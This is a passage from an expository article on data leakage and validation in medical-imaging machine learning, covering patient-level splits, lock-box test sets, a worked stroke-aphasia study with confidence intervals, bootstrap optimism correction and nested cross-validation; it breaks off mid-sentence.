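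If the test data also contain slices from the same people, there is no such warning. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three networks on several collections of brain scans using nested five-fold cross-validation, once splitting the data by patient and once by slice. The table gives the range of per-slice accuracies across the three networks.

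| Data | People | Split by patient | Split by slice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's disease, OASIS | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's disease, small samples from OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's disease, PPMI | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's disease, one hospital | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random diagnoses | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

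The last row shows that the networks could achieve these scores by recognising people, without learning anything about disease. The OASIS rows show that the problem is worse in small samples. With 34 people instead of 200, accuracy on new people fell by about 12 points, while accuracy on people already seen in training stayed the same or rose. Yagis and colleagues note that their networks fitted the training data too closely, and that reducing this might have narrowed the gap.

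Repeat scans cause the same problem. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had several scans each and splitting by image raised accuracy by eight points. They also report that two groups ran the public code of a study that reported 99% accuracy, and both got 82%. They suspected that the original study had scans of the same people on both sides of the split, but its description was too unclear to confirm this.

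Duplicates are harder to notice, because they may carry different file names and no patient identifiers. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) examined a popular collection of 7,200 brain tumour images on the data platform Kaggle. They found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test images (79%) had a copy among the training images, although the collection's curator had released a new version in February 2026 and stated that it contained no duplicates and no overlap between training and test images.

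Many of these copies were mirrored or rotated. The first search didn't look for such changes and had linked only 757 test images to the training set. The researchers also traced most of the tumour images to an older collection with patient identifiers. Of the 233 patients in that collection, 209 had images in both the training and test sets. Only 87 test images had no detected link to the training images through either a copy or a shared patient.

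When Duong and colleagues kept all images of each known patient together in cross-validation, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points compared with their earlier evaluation. That evaluation had already kept the more obvious duplicates together, so the total effect of leakage in this collection is probably larger. They also found that a simple classifier could use image size, shape and colour format alone to tell tumour images from tumour-free ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 75% for always answering "tumour". Grouping by patient doesn't remove this clue, and a lock box drawn from the same collection would also contain it.

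Fitting a processing step on all patients also leaks information from the lock box. Feature selection is the most dangerous case because it uses the diagnoses. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 measurements per scan, none of them related to the disease, and selects the one that correlates most strongly with the diagnosis in all 500 patients. That correlation will be about 0.18 by chance alone, and it will tend to appear in the locked patients too, because their data helped to select the measurement. Normalisation, such as subtracting the average brightness of all the scans, doesn't use the diagnoses and probably does less harm, but there is no reason to include the locked patients in the average.

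El Jiani, Banou and colleagues (2026), in *Slice-level vs. volumetric radiomics for molecular subtyping of breast cancer*, cite experiments by Demircioğlu on ten public data sets of measurements from medical images. Selecting features before cross-validation raised the AUROC by up to 0.15 and accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. In their own study of 88 patients, El Jiani and colleagues correctly selected features and filled in missing values within each training fold.

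But they also reversed the predictions wherever the AUROC was below 0.5, which requires knowing the test patients' diagnoses. Each fold had only three or four patients with the rarer type of tumour. If they did this fold by fold, a useless model would have averaged an AUROC of about 0.65. They report averages of 0.63 for slices and 0.68 for whole tumours.

Information about the locked patients can also leak in through pretrained networks. Researchers with few scans often start from weights trained by others on a larger collection. If the locked patients come from a public data set, their scans may be in that collection. Wen and colleagues give the example of a network that is first trained to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from healthy brains and then adapted to recognise mild cognitive impairment. If some of the healthy people in the second task's test set were in the first task's training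 set, the network has already been trained to classify them as healthy.

They suspected this in one of the 32 studies they reviewed but did not measure its effect. Pretraining on the images without the diagnoses is probably less harmful than splitting by slice. The safest scans to lock away are those that have never been public or that the hospital made after the pretrained network's release.

Researchers can also lock the box too late. *FDNet* (2026), which presents a network that outlines the hippocampus in brain scans, first tested the network on randomly chosen slices. To rule out leakage, it then held out 19 people and ran five-fold cross-validation on 162 others, keeping each person's scans together. But the earlier experiments had used a random half of the same 322 scans, so some of the 19 people had probably already influenced the network's design.

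### How common leakage is

Wen and colleagues found clear leakage in 6 of the 32 studies they reviewed, and descriptions too vague to rule it out in another 10. A more recent review of 44 studies, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025), reports accuracies of 66% to 90% for the 27 studies at low risk of leakage and 95% to 99% for those at high risk. The two groups may also differ in how hard their tasks were, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. Young and colleagues also cite one study in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the data were split correctly. Those figures match one of the networks of Yagis and colleagues, so they are probably not additional evidence.

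Leakage seems to have become less common. According to Young and colleagues, the share of studies at high risk of leakage fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, although the first figure comes from only three studies. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026), a systematic review, rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk, based on how they described their data handling. But in the review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, about 31% of studies cut scans into slices or patches, and those that fed them to neural networks seldom said whether they had kept each person's images on the same side of the split. Leakage inflates scores so much in these studies that a very high accuracy deserves little trust unless the paper describes the split.

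EEG research has the same problem. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (2026) examined 119 evaluations from 95 papers and found leakage in 74 of them. The median best accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without.

### A preregistered lock box for cerebral palsy

Segado, Prosser and colleagues (2026) combined a lock box with preregistration in *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*. Their model had to predict from a one- to two-minute video, rather than a scan, whether clinicians had judged an infant's "fidgety" movements to be absent. Most infants make these small movements at three to four months, and their absence is a strong sign of cerebral palsy.

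The researchers had one video from each of 925 infants at a hospital in Philadelphia, and they locked away the videos of 186 infants, 19 of whom lacked fidgety movements. They registered the list of these 186 infants before choosing the software that tracks the limbs. They registered the 38 measurements of movement before training the model, and the finished model in June 2024, before opening the box. They could therefore tune the model on the other infants, and outsiders can check that it was final before the test.

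The model had an AUROC of 0.77 on the locked infants. Repeated five-fold cross-validation on the other infants had given 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lock-box score was slightly higher, so there is no sign that the cross-validation score was inflated. But with only 19 positive infants, the standard error of the lock-box score is about 0.065 by a common approximation, so the comparison could easily have missed moderate inflation. There was also little reason to expect much inflation, since clinicians had chosen the measurements in advance and a program had selected the model within a one-hour limit.

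Segado and colleagues also tested another group's model, which initially had an AUROC of 0.86. Its code split the data by record instead of by infant. After they corrected the split, the AUROC fell to 0.60, below the 0.77 of their own model on the same infants. A comparison of the published figures would have ranked the other group's model higher.

Even careful researchers can easily start tuning on their lock box. Segado and colleagues had not registered a cut-off for calling an infant at risk and, for illustration, chose the one that worked best on the locked infants. It identified 10 of the 19 positive infants and raised 16 false alarms among the other 167. A cut-off chosen in the same way on a separate validation set of 93 infants, then applied to the locked infants, identified 11 of the 19 but raised 41 false alarms. Segado and colleagues warn that choosing a cut-off after seeing the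 results can make them too optimistic, and they plan to register it in advance in future studies.

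## A stroke study worked through: 758 patients, four folds and one lock box

Many people have difficulty producing or understanding language after a stroke, a condition called aphasia. In *Predicting recovery following stroke*, White, Saranti and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to recognise, from a brain scan and three clinical facts, whether a survivor's speech was still impaired. They followed the lock-box procedure of Hosseini and colleagues, and Howard Bowman worked on both papers.

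The data came from 758 English-speaking stroke survivors in PLORAS, a research database of scans and language tests. That is a large sample for this field. *Machine learning models in post-stroke aphasia* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies, and the largest sample it lists is 231 patients. Each of the 758 survivors had described a picture aloud, and 34% scored in the aphasic range. A model that classifies everyone as non-aphasic would therefore be 66% accurate.

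The three clinical facts were how severe the speech problem was just after the stroke, how much of the left half of the brain was damaged, and how long after the stroke the language test took place. For their most successful networks, White and colleagues drew these facts into the image as symbols. For example, a triangle stood for moderate initial severity, and a pentagon grew with the size of the damage. They placed a few brain regions cut out of the scan beside the symbols. The network was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design, already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs.

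### Tuning on four groups

White and colleagues divided the patients into five groups of about 152, matched on the three clinical facts and the picture-description score. They kept one group as the lock box and used the other four for cross-validation, so each network trained on three groups (about 455 patients) and was validated on the fourth.

The researchers used the validation folds to choose the learning rate and the number of brain regions, and to stop training early, at the lowest validation loss within 200 passes through the training data. The loss measures error, taking into account how confident the network was, and was weighted to allow for the smaller number of aphasic patients. They tried learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.0005, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, which set the random elements of training. Four folds, three rates and 20 seeds make 240 training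 runs for one type of network.

To choose the regions, they first trained a network on whole scans and ranked 116 regions by their influence on its output. They then cross-validated images showing the top 3 to 12 regions, with each of the three learning rates. Eight regions gave the lowest validation loss for images without symbols, and seven for images with them. (The abstract gives eight for the best network, but the methods section gives seven.)

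The reported lock-box scores are averages over the four folds and the 20 seeds, so they describe a typical network trained on 455 patients.

### What the lock box showed

White and colleagues compared nine types of network with logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
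| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | Seven regions and clinical symbols | 0.866 | 0.854 |
| ResNet-18 | Whole scan and clinical symbols | 0.838 | 0.829 |
| Logistic regression | Three clinical facts | 0.847 | 0.813 |
| ResNet-18 | Eight regions | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Three-dimensional ResNet | Whole scan | 0.818 | 0.805 |

The other five networks had balanced accuracies from 0.800 to 0.819. None of the networks that saw only the scan did better than logistic regression on three numbers. Logistic regression scored 0.678 with the size of the damage alone, 0.757 with initial severity added and 0.813 with all three. White and colleagues found the regression's performance surprisingly good and do not claim that deep learning substantially outperforms traditional methods.

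They give several reasons to trust the scores. They removed the locked patients before any tuning and write that they opened the box only once. They acknowledge that choosing the number of regions by a single layer of cross-validation can overfit, but a network that had overfitted should do worse on the locked patients. Testing on those patients also makes the comparison with logistic regression fair, because fitting noise in the development set doesn't raise a flexible model's lock-box score.

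These are good reasons to think that tuning on the validation folds did not inflate the scores. But readers can't tell how much overfitting the lock box revealed, because White and colleagues don't report the cross-validated accuracies alongside the lock-box ones. The lock-box accuracies also depend partly on which 152 patients happened to be in it.

### Five points either way

White and colleagues report a best accuracy of 0.866 ± 0.02. With 152 patients, the standard error is √(0.866 × 0.134 / 152) = 0.028, so the 95% interval is about ±5.4 percentage points, from 81% to 92%.

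The interval is even wider for balanced accuracy, because the aphasic patients are a third of the group but count for half of the score. If the box has the same 34% share of aphasic patients as the whole data set, it holds about 52 of them and 100 others. The two published scores then imply that the network was right about roughly 82% of the aphasic patients and 89% of the others. The standard error of the balanced accuracy is

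½ · √( 0.82 × 0.18 / 52 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 100 ) = 0.031,

and the 95% interval extends about six points each way.

| Variation behind the interval | Accuracy 0.866 | Balanced accuracy 0.854 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between random seeds, apparently (2023 preprint) | ± 0.2 points | ± 0.2 points |
| Between the four folds (2024 paper) | ± 2 points | ± 1 point |
| Between samples of 152 patients | ± 5.4 points | ± 6 points |

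The narrowest interval comes from a preprint with the same title by White, Saranti and colleagues (2023). For the published version, White and colleagues calculated the interval from the spread between the four folds and corrected for the training data the folds share. This better measures how much the result depends on the training patients. But the networks from all four folds classified the same locked patients, so if the lock box happens to contain ten unusually easy cases, all the networks score higher and the spread between them stays small.

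The uncertainty is even larger for the 286 survivors whose aphasia was moderate or severe at first, a group that White and colleagues consider the hardest to predict. About 57 of them are in the lock box. The best network's accuracy for this group was 0.820. The paper reports an interval of ± 0.04, but the uncertainty from sampling patients is ± 0.10 on its own.

### A lead of three patients

The best network's accuracy was 0.019 higher than that of logistic regression. In a box of 152, that is about three patients.

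Both models classified the same people, so comparing their separate intervals would be wrong. If the test set happens to include many patients with obvious impairments, both scores rise, and this effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison therefore uses only the patients whom one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A lead of three could mean that the network alone was right about 3 patients and logistic regression alone about none, or that the counts were 23 and 20. If the models were equally good, each of these patients would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 3 to 0, in either direction, would occur 25% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 23 to 20 about 76% of the time. No split with a difference of three is statistically significant.

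The network's lead in balanced accuracy is larger, at 4.1 points. Under the same assumption about the make-up of the lock box, the network correctly classified about six more aphasic patients than logistic regression did, and about three fewer of the others. Part of the lead could come from a different balance between the two kinds of error, since the networks' stopping rule gave extra weight to aphasic patients and White and colleagues mention no such weighting for logistic regression. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 0.899 for the network and 0.872 for logistic regression.

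A single network with these accuracies must disagree with the other model about at least nine patients. The standard error of the difference in balanced accuracy is then at least 2.3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 8.6 points. The network is probably better, but 152 patients are too few to be sure.

In an appendix, White and colleagues reach a more confident conclusion with a different test. They refitted logistic regression four times, each time on three of the four development groups, as they had done with the networks. Its balanced accuracy was 0.810, almost unchanged. They then compared the four lock-box accuracies of each model in a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by a measure of its spread. An ordinary t-test treats the four differences as independent, but any two of the training sets share two thirds of their patients, and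 all the models are tested on the same lock box.

To correct for this, White and colleagues simulated 800 comparisons between two equally good classifiers. The usual tests found a difference in far more than the intended 5% of comparisons. Multiplying the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent differences minus one) by 0.45 reduced the rate to 4.65%. With this correction, the best network was significantly better than four of the nine other models, including logistic regression (p = 0.044 after adjusting for the nine comparisons). It was not significantly better than the runner-up, the ResNet-18 that was given the whole scan with symbols.

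That p-value depends heavily on the factor of 0.45. The researchers also tried 0.4, which is stricter than their simulation required. At 0.4, none of the nine comparisons would remain significant. The simulation also used linear discriminant analysis on 18 artificial measurements, which has no random seeds. The networks' fold scores seem to be averages over 20 seeds, and averaging reduces the spread between folds and so increases the test statistic. A factor calibrated on the simpler classifier may not suit such averages.

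White and colleagues write that they would have preferred to treat the patient as the unit of the test, but that this would take hundreds or thousands of retraining runs. Retraining is necessary if the test is to account for chance variation in the training sample. But we can test whether the finished models differ on new patients without retraining, by counting the lock-box patients on whom they disagree. The outputs needed for this probably exist, because the published code, ClearExplanationsAI's *CLEAR-MRI*, includes a script that calculates the AUROC from saved results.

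### Ten models on one lock box

The best of ten lock-box scores is inflated for the same reason as the best cross-validated score. White and colleagues acknowledge this. They say two lock boxes would be ideal, one to find the best model and another to measure its accuracy, but that with only ten models there is "not likely to be a large inflation" from using one.

The best-of-many formula mostly supports them. With a standard error of 3.1 points and ten equally good models, the winner's balanced accuracy would be too high by an average of 1.5 points if the scores correlate at 0.9, and 2.6 points if they correlate at 0.7. The excess is smaller if the winner is better than the rest. Even 2.6 points is less than the uncertainty from having only 152 patients, though it is as large as the winner's lead over the runner-up.

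Creating a second lock box by splitting the 152 patients into two groups of 76 would have widened the interval around the final accuracy to 7.7 points each way. White and colleagues could have avoided the problem without splitting the lock box by choosing the best of the ten models on the validation folds and treating only that model's lock-box score as the main result.

White and colleagues also used the lock box to score more than ten models. The preprint describes twelve, including two that used white matter (the brain's wiring), and makes the same argument with "we have 12". One of the two had a balanced accuracy of 0.834, which would have ranked second in the published paper. The paper also gives scores for three deeper networks, six other combinations of clinical symbols, a version without the pretrained weights and two smaller logistic regressions. A graph also shows the lock-box accuracy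 for different numbers of regions, although the researchers stress that they chose the number using only the validation loss.

Most of these extra scores did not harm the main result, because White and colleagues did not use them to select the model they present as best. The highest balanced accuracy in the paper is 0.866, from a network given initial severity and recovery time but not the size of the damage. They do not count it as their best result because they had not used cross-validation to choose that combination of inputs. This restraint makes the 0.854 more believable. But even if the lock box was "opened once", they scored the locked patients more than once, and they don't say whether they had designed all ten models before they saw the first lock-box score.

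Some of the patients in the lock box may also have influenced the design through earlier research. White and colleagues took the format of their whole-scan images, and one of their network designs, from a 2018 study of 1,211 PLORAS scans. Their patients were scanned between 2010 and 2020, so the two samples probably overlap. Any advantage from this would have gone mainly to the whole-scan networks, not to the winning model.

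### Matched groups and ranked regions

White and colleagues matched the groups on the outcome, the picture-description score, so they used the locked patients' scores before training began. This is ordinary stratification, and the networks learned nothing about individual locked patients from it.

But the matching makes the test easier than a real application. The lock box had nearly the same mix of severity, damage, recovery time and outcome as the development set, which a new hospital's patients would not have. White and colleagues acknowledge that the matching will have raised their accuracies. They also point out that all the scans came from research scanners, not the ones hospitals use in routine care.

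Matching can also make a score more precise than the standard error formula suggests, because it keeps the lock box from getting too many easy cases. The effect here seems small. The best network correctly classified about 82% of patients with moderate or severe initial aphasia, which implies about 89% of the others. Fixing the proportions of these two groups removes only about 1% of the score's variance. Matching on the other variables may remove somewhat more, but the interval would still be about five points each way.

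White and colleagues ranked the brain regions with a program called CLEAR Image, which replaces a region in one patient's scan with the same region from another scan and records how the network's output changes. They averaged the results over 100 predictions but don't say which patients these came from, and neither does ClearExplanationsAI in its description of the code. White and colleagues do say that they did all training and validation on the first four groups, so the predictions were probably for development patients.

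If they were drawn from all 758, about 20 would have been locked patients. The damage would probably still be limited, because CLEAR Image measures what changes the network's output and doesn't use the true diagnosis. The damage would be worse if the network behind the ranking had trained on the locked patients, since their diagnoses would then have helped to choose the regions. One sentence in the methods section would have settled this. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, a study of brain-imaging predictions, recommends that researchers record such details on information sheets, but warns that outsiders can't easily check the sheets when the data are not public.

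### A larger follow-up without a lock box

White and colleagues call replication in new data, preferably by another group, the ultimate test. *Deep convolutional neural networks outperform vanilla machine learning when predicting language outcomes* (Hope, Bowman and colleagues, 2025) provides some further evidence but does not meet that test, because three of its four researchers had also worked on the earlier study and the patients again came from PLORAS.

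They used up to 1,367 patients and predicted 34 test scores directly, instead of classifying patients as aphasic or non-aphasic. They had no lock box. They split the patients in half at random, trained on each half and tested on the other, and did this five times. A three-dimensional network had a smaller average error on all 34 scores than boosted decision trees, a strong conventional method, and the difference was significant on 30. The five repetitions reuse the same patients, so the p-values may be somewhat too small.

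For the picture-description task, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose only from 0.67 to 0.69. The conventional method also lacked data on initial severity, which had helped logistic regression so much in the earlier study. The follow-up therefore suggests that networks can get slightly more out of a scan than conventional methods can, but it doesn't show that they outperform predictions based on the three clinical facts.

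The small lead in the earlier study may be partly due to its size. *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms* predicted stroke severity from MRI and found that a neural network did worse than linear regression with 100 training patients but better with 900. White and colleagues trained each network on about 455 patients.

Hope and colleagues also correct the description of the task, writing that it is predicting outcomes rather than recovery. Like White and colleagues, they used scans taken at about the time of the language test, on average almost four years after the stroke. A model for newly admitted patients would have to use early scans, so a lock box drawn from these data cannot test such a model.

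## The case for using every patient in cross-validation

White and colleagues held out a fifth of their stroke patients as a lock-box test set and got a score that could be off by more than five points either way. Many medical statisticians consider this a poor trade-off. The network can't train on the held-out patients, a loss that matters most when the study is small, and the score depends on which few patients happened to be held out. These statisticians would train on everyone and estimate performance by resampling, which means repeating the whole development process on different parts of the data.

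### Why statisticians object to splitting

Steyerberg (2018), in *Validation in prediction research*, calls for an end to random data splitting. His cautionary example is a study of 54 leukaemia patients that used 44 to develop a model for predicting relapse and the other 10 to test it. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model had classified exactly those three as high-risk.

To find out how reliable such a result is, Steyerberg simulated 100,000 tests of models whose true AUROC he knew. The table shows how often a test on ten patients, three of whom relapsed, gave a perfect score or one below chance. It also shows the range that contained 95% of the scores for this test and for one on 333 patients, 100 of whom relapsed.

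| True AUROC | Perfect score, 10 patients | Below chance, 10 patients | 95% range, 10 patients | 95% range, 333 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 6% | 15% | 0.29–1.00 | 0.64–0.76 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 5% | 0.43–1.00 | 0.75–0.85 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1% | 0.62–1.00 | 0.86–0.93 |

Steyerberg calls a test with three relapses "merely window-dressing" and asks for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. In the running example, where 30% of 500 patients are ill, a lock box would need about 333 patients to meet this standard, leaving 167 for development. The example's lock box of 100 patients contains only 30 who are ill, and White and colleagues' lock box contained about 52 aphasic patients. Cross-validation tests on all 500 patients, including 150 who are ill, so it meets the standard.

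He also gives an example of a small test set that didn't prevent exaggeration. MammaPrint, a breast cancer test based on the activity of 70 genes, came from a study that used 78 women for development and 19 for validation. It reported that women in the high-risk group had 18 times the risk of the others. The figure fell to 5.1 in a later study of 295 women and to 2.4 in a trial with 6,693.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, tested data splitting on the records of 20,207 people from a clinical trial, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days of an injury. They used logistic regression to predict the deaths from four clinical variables and ten columns of random noise. The model had an AUROC of 0.815 when fitted to everyone. They then drew 500 samples at each of several sizes, fitted the model to 70% of each sample (140 people in a sample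 of 200) and tested it on the rest. In small samples, the test scores varied widely and were too low on average. Fitting the model to the whole sample and correcting its score by bootstrapping, a form of resampling, gave estimates closer to 0.815.

This comparison is partly unfair to splitting. A model fitted to 140 people is worse than one fitted to 20,207, so a test score below 0.815 may accurately measure a poor model. The wide variation in scores is a better argument against splitting, because a researcher with one split can't tell a lucky test set from a good model.

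Collins and colleagues also warn that a researcher who dislikes the test score can split the data again until a better one appears. Registering the list of lock-box patients in advance prevents this. Researchers can misuse cross-validation in a similar way by reshuffling the folds or changing their number, and Collins and colleagues advise against choosing the number of folds based on the result it gives.

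Despite such criticism, splitting remains common. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023) reviewed 119 studies and found that 54 had split their data, 39 of them at random. Thirty-nine studies used bootstrapping and 19 used cross-validation.

The statisticians developed their argument mainly for regression models with a few dozen inputs, and one part of it doesn't apply to neural networks. Steyerberg, like Collins and colleagues, regards splitting as unnecessary in very large samples, because a model's score on its own training data is then nearly correct. Zhang and colleagues showed that for a network this score can be badly wrong. A network always needs a test on cases outside its training data, and the question is whether these have to be the same patients every time.

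### Bootstrap correction in steps

A bootstrap sample is a set of patients drawn at random from the study, with replacement, until it is as large as the study. Some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The idea is that a bootstrap sample relates to the study roughly as the study relates to the whole population, so the drop in performance from the bootstrap sample to the study should resemble the drop from the study to new patients. Collins and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

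1. Develop the model on all patients and score it on the same patients. This is the apparent performance.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample.
3. Develop a new model on the bootstrap sample, repeating every step of the original development, including any selection of inputs.
4. Score this model on the bootstrap sample and on the original patients. The difference is the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, preferably at least 500 times, and average the optimism.
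6. Subtract the average optimism from the apparent performance.

If the apparent AUROC is 0.88 and the average optimism is 0.06, the corrected AUROC is 0.82. The deployed model is the one from step 1, which was trained on every patient.

This procedure is rarely practical for neural networks. Suppose development consists of comparing 50 configurations (complete sets of hyperparameters) by five-fold cross-validation and then training the best one on all patients. That takes 251 training runs, and 500 bootstrap rounds would repeat them all 500 times. Collins and colleagues concede that resampling may not be feasible for models such as deep networks, which would make a split necessary. In that case they strongly recommend very large development and test sets, which researchers with a few hundred scans don't have.

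Faster computers wouldn't solve the problem, because the correction also breaks down for a model that memorises its training data. With 500 patients, the chance that a given patient appears in a bootstrap sample is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^500 ≈ 0.632.

Suppose the diagnoses are random, half of them "ill", and the network memorises them all, so its apparent accuracy is 100%. A network trained on a bootstrap sample also scores 100% on that sample. On the original patients, it correctly classifies the 63.2% it has memorised and about half of the rest, for an accuracy of 81.6%. The estimated optimism is the difference between these two scores, 18.4 points. Subtracting it from the apparent accuracy gives a corrected accuracy of 81.6%, although the network would be right only half the time on new patients. A memorising network with a true accuracy of 80% would get a corrected accuracy of about 93%.

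Scoring each network only on the patients missing from its bootstrap sample would fix this, but that is a kind of cross-validation. The repeated patients also cause problems during tuning, because copies of one patient can land in both the training and validation folds. Cross-validation is therefore the practical way to use every patient for networks, and according to Collins and colleagues it often performs about as well as bootstrapping.

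### Nested cross-validation as an algorithm

Ordinary cross-validation gives an inflated score when the researcher also uses it to choose the configuration. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the choice without the patients who provide the score. With 500 patients, five outer folds, five inner folds and 50 configurations, it works like this:

1. Divide the patients into five outer folds of 100.
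2. Put the first outer fold aside and divide the other 400 patients into five inner folds of 80.
3. For each of the 50 configurations, train five networks, each on 320 patients, and score each on the 80 left out. Average the five scores.
4. Train a network with the best configuration on all 400 patients and score it on the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores.
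6. To get a network for use, run the search once more on all 500 patients and train a network with the winning configuration on all of them.

Each outer fold needs 50 × 5 = 250 training runs for the search and one for the test, so the estimate takes 5 × 251 = 1,255 runs. Step 6 adds 251 more, for a total of 1,506. The table compares this with the other designs, assuming each run takes ten minutes and a single computer does them one at a time.

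| Design | Training runs | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock box of 100, five-fold cross-validation on the other 400 | 251 | 1.7 days |
| Nested cross-validation, including the final network | 1,506 | 10.5 days |
| Bootstrap correction with 500 rounds | 125,751 | 2.4 years |

Ten days of computing is inconvenient, but it usually costs less than recruiting another 100 patients. The trade-off is less favourable for large three-dimensional networks, which may take hours per run.

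Researchers do run nested designs of this size. *EMFE* (2026), which classifies images of blood cells to detect malaria, used 20 outer folds and a 15-step search within each. Before every fit, its program checks that no patient is on both sides of the split, and stops if it finds one. This check takes a few lines of code and would have caught several of the leaks described earlier, where the data had correct patient identifiers.

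Tsamardinos and colleagues developed a correction that needs less computation, because it resamples the predictions without retraining any networks. Ordinary cross-validation of 50 configurations produces a table with a row for each of the 500 patients and a column for each configuration. Each entry is a prediction from a network that had not trained on that patient. The program draws rows with replacement, finds the configuration that does best on them and scores it on the rows it didn't draw. It repeats this many times and averages the scores. Choosing a configuration that did well by luck doesn't inflate the average, because each score comes from patients who had no influence on that selection. The correction needs only the 251 training runs of ordinary cross-validation, but the table has to contain every configuration that the researcher tried.

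### Why it scores a procedure and not a network

Nested cross-validation can select a different configuration in each of the five outer folds, so it doesn't produce a single best one, as Wainer and Cawley (2021) point out in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. A sixth search on all the patients chooses the final configuration, and no patients are left to test the resulting network.

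Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, state the difference formally. Let g be a finished network and R(g) its true error rate. Let F be the entire procedure, which turns a set D of training patients and a random seed ξ into a network. A lock box estimates

R(g)

for the one network that the researcher tests on it. Cross-validation estimates

the average of R(F(D, ξ)) over training sets D and seeds ξ.

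Tuning and early stopping can be part of F as long as everything they use comes from D. The average then reflects any loss in performance from bad tuning.

Supporters of cross-validation openly accept using a configuration's estimated performance as the estimate for the final model. *Just Add Data* (2022) describes JADBio, a program that develops models automatically and does this with the winning configuration. It trains the final model on all the data so that it will "not lose any samples" to estimation. Its developers warn that the winning configuration's cross-validated score is too optimistic to show to users without a correction.

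Whether the substitution is acceptable depends on how much networks produced by the same procedure differ. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, they differed by up to six points. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, advise researchers to state which of the two quantities they want to estimate before deciding how to split the data.

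### When nesting or tuning may be unnecessary

Nested cross-validation is often more than a researcher needs to choose a classifier. Wainer and Cawley compared it with what they call flat cross-validation, which uses the same folds to select the hyperparameters and to compute the score. They used 115 two-class data sets and 12 types of classifier, including a small neural network. They split each data set in half six times, used each method to choose a classifier on one half, and measured the accuracy of that classifier on the other.

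When choosing among the three strongest types of classifier, the two methods agreed in 71% of cases, compared with 33% for random choices. Among all 12 types, they agreed in 62% of cases, compared with 8%. Where they disagreed, the difference in accuracy was usually too small to matter. Wainer and Cawley compared the gain from nesting with the error of the nested estimate itself, which had a median of 0.41 percentage points across the data sets, and found that the gain was typically smaller.

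This result supports using flat cross-validation to choose a method but not to report its performance, because the scores are still too high, as Wainer and Cawley acknowledge. They also warn scientists not to use flat scores as evidence that one method is better than another. For example, gradient boosting (a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones) had the best average rank by flat scores but only the third best by nested scores. Wainer and Cawley suspect that its extra hyperparameter gave it more room to overfit.

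All 12 classifier types had one to three hyperparameters. Wainer and Cawley are less confident about deep networks, which have many more. They cite experiments by Cawley and Talbot in which the classifier with more hyperparameters had the better cross-validated score but the worse test error. A researcher who compares a heavily tuned network with a simple regression faces the same risk and should use nested cross-validation or keep a lock box.

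Another way to use every patient is to skip the tuning. In *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016), Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues compared default settings with tuned ones in 31 brain-image classification tasks of 80 to 400 observations each. They used linear classifiers, which add up weighted measurements. The hyperparameter C sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and its usual default is 1. In each task they repeatedly set aside half the data for testing and chose C by cross-validation on the other half.

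For classifiers that use all the selected voxels, tuning C generally gave no better accuracy than leaving it at 1, except when the signal was strong or there were many observations. For sparse classifiers, which set most weights to zero, the default was better in difficult tasks. In easier tasks, it was better to tune C and then average the models from the different folds.

A researcher who accepts the default settings needs only one configuration, so five training runs give a fair cross-validated score and a sixth trains the final network on every patient. But it is unclear how far this advice extends to neural networks. A linear classifier has one setting, which hardly matters over a wide range, while a network has a dozen, and some learning rates prevent it from learning at all. The nearest equivalent to a linear classifier's default is probably the settings published with a pretrained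 network. Also, most of the comparisons by Varoquaux and colleagues involved different recordings of the same person, not diagnoses of new patients.

The same experiments show that cross-validation doesn't solve the problem of small samples. Its accuracy was often more than ten points above or below the accuracy on the held-out half of the data. Some of that difference must come from the held-out halves, which were also small. Varoquaux and colleagues recommend leaving out a random 20% of the data and repeating this 10 to 50 times. Eve and colleagues recently found that 20 such splits can reduce the noise in a score as much as using a test set up to 11 times larger.

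### Buturović's experiment with radiographs and skin lesions

Until recently, most of the evidence for cross-validation came from regression models and other simple classifiers. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, tested it on neural networks and medical images. He used chest radiographs with and without pneumonia, and photographs of skin lesions, some benign and the rest malignant or premalignant. He drew development sets of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images from each collection and reserved 21,348 radiographs and 2,003 skin images for testing.

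He compared three ways of scoring configurations during tuning:

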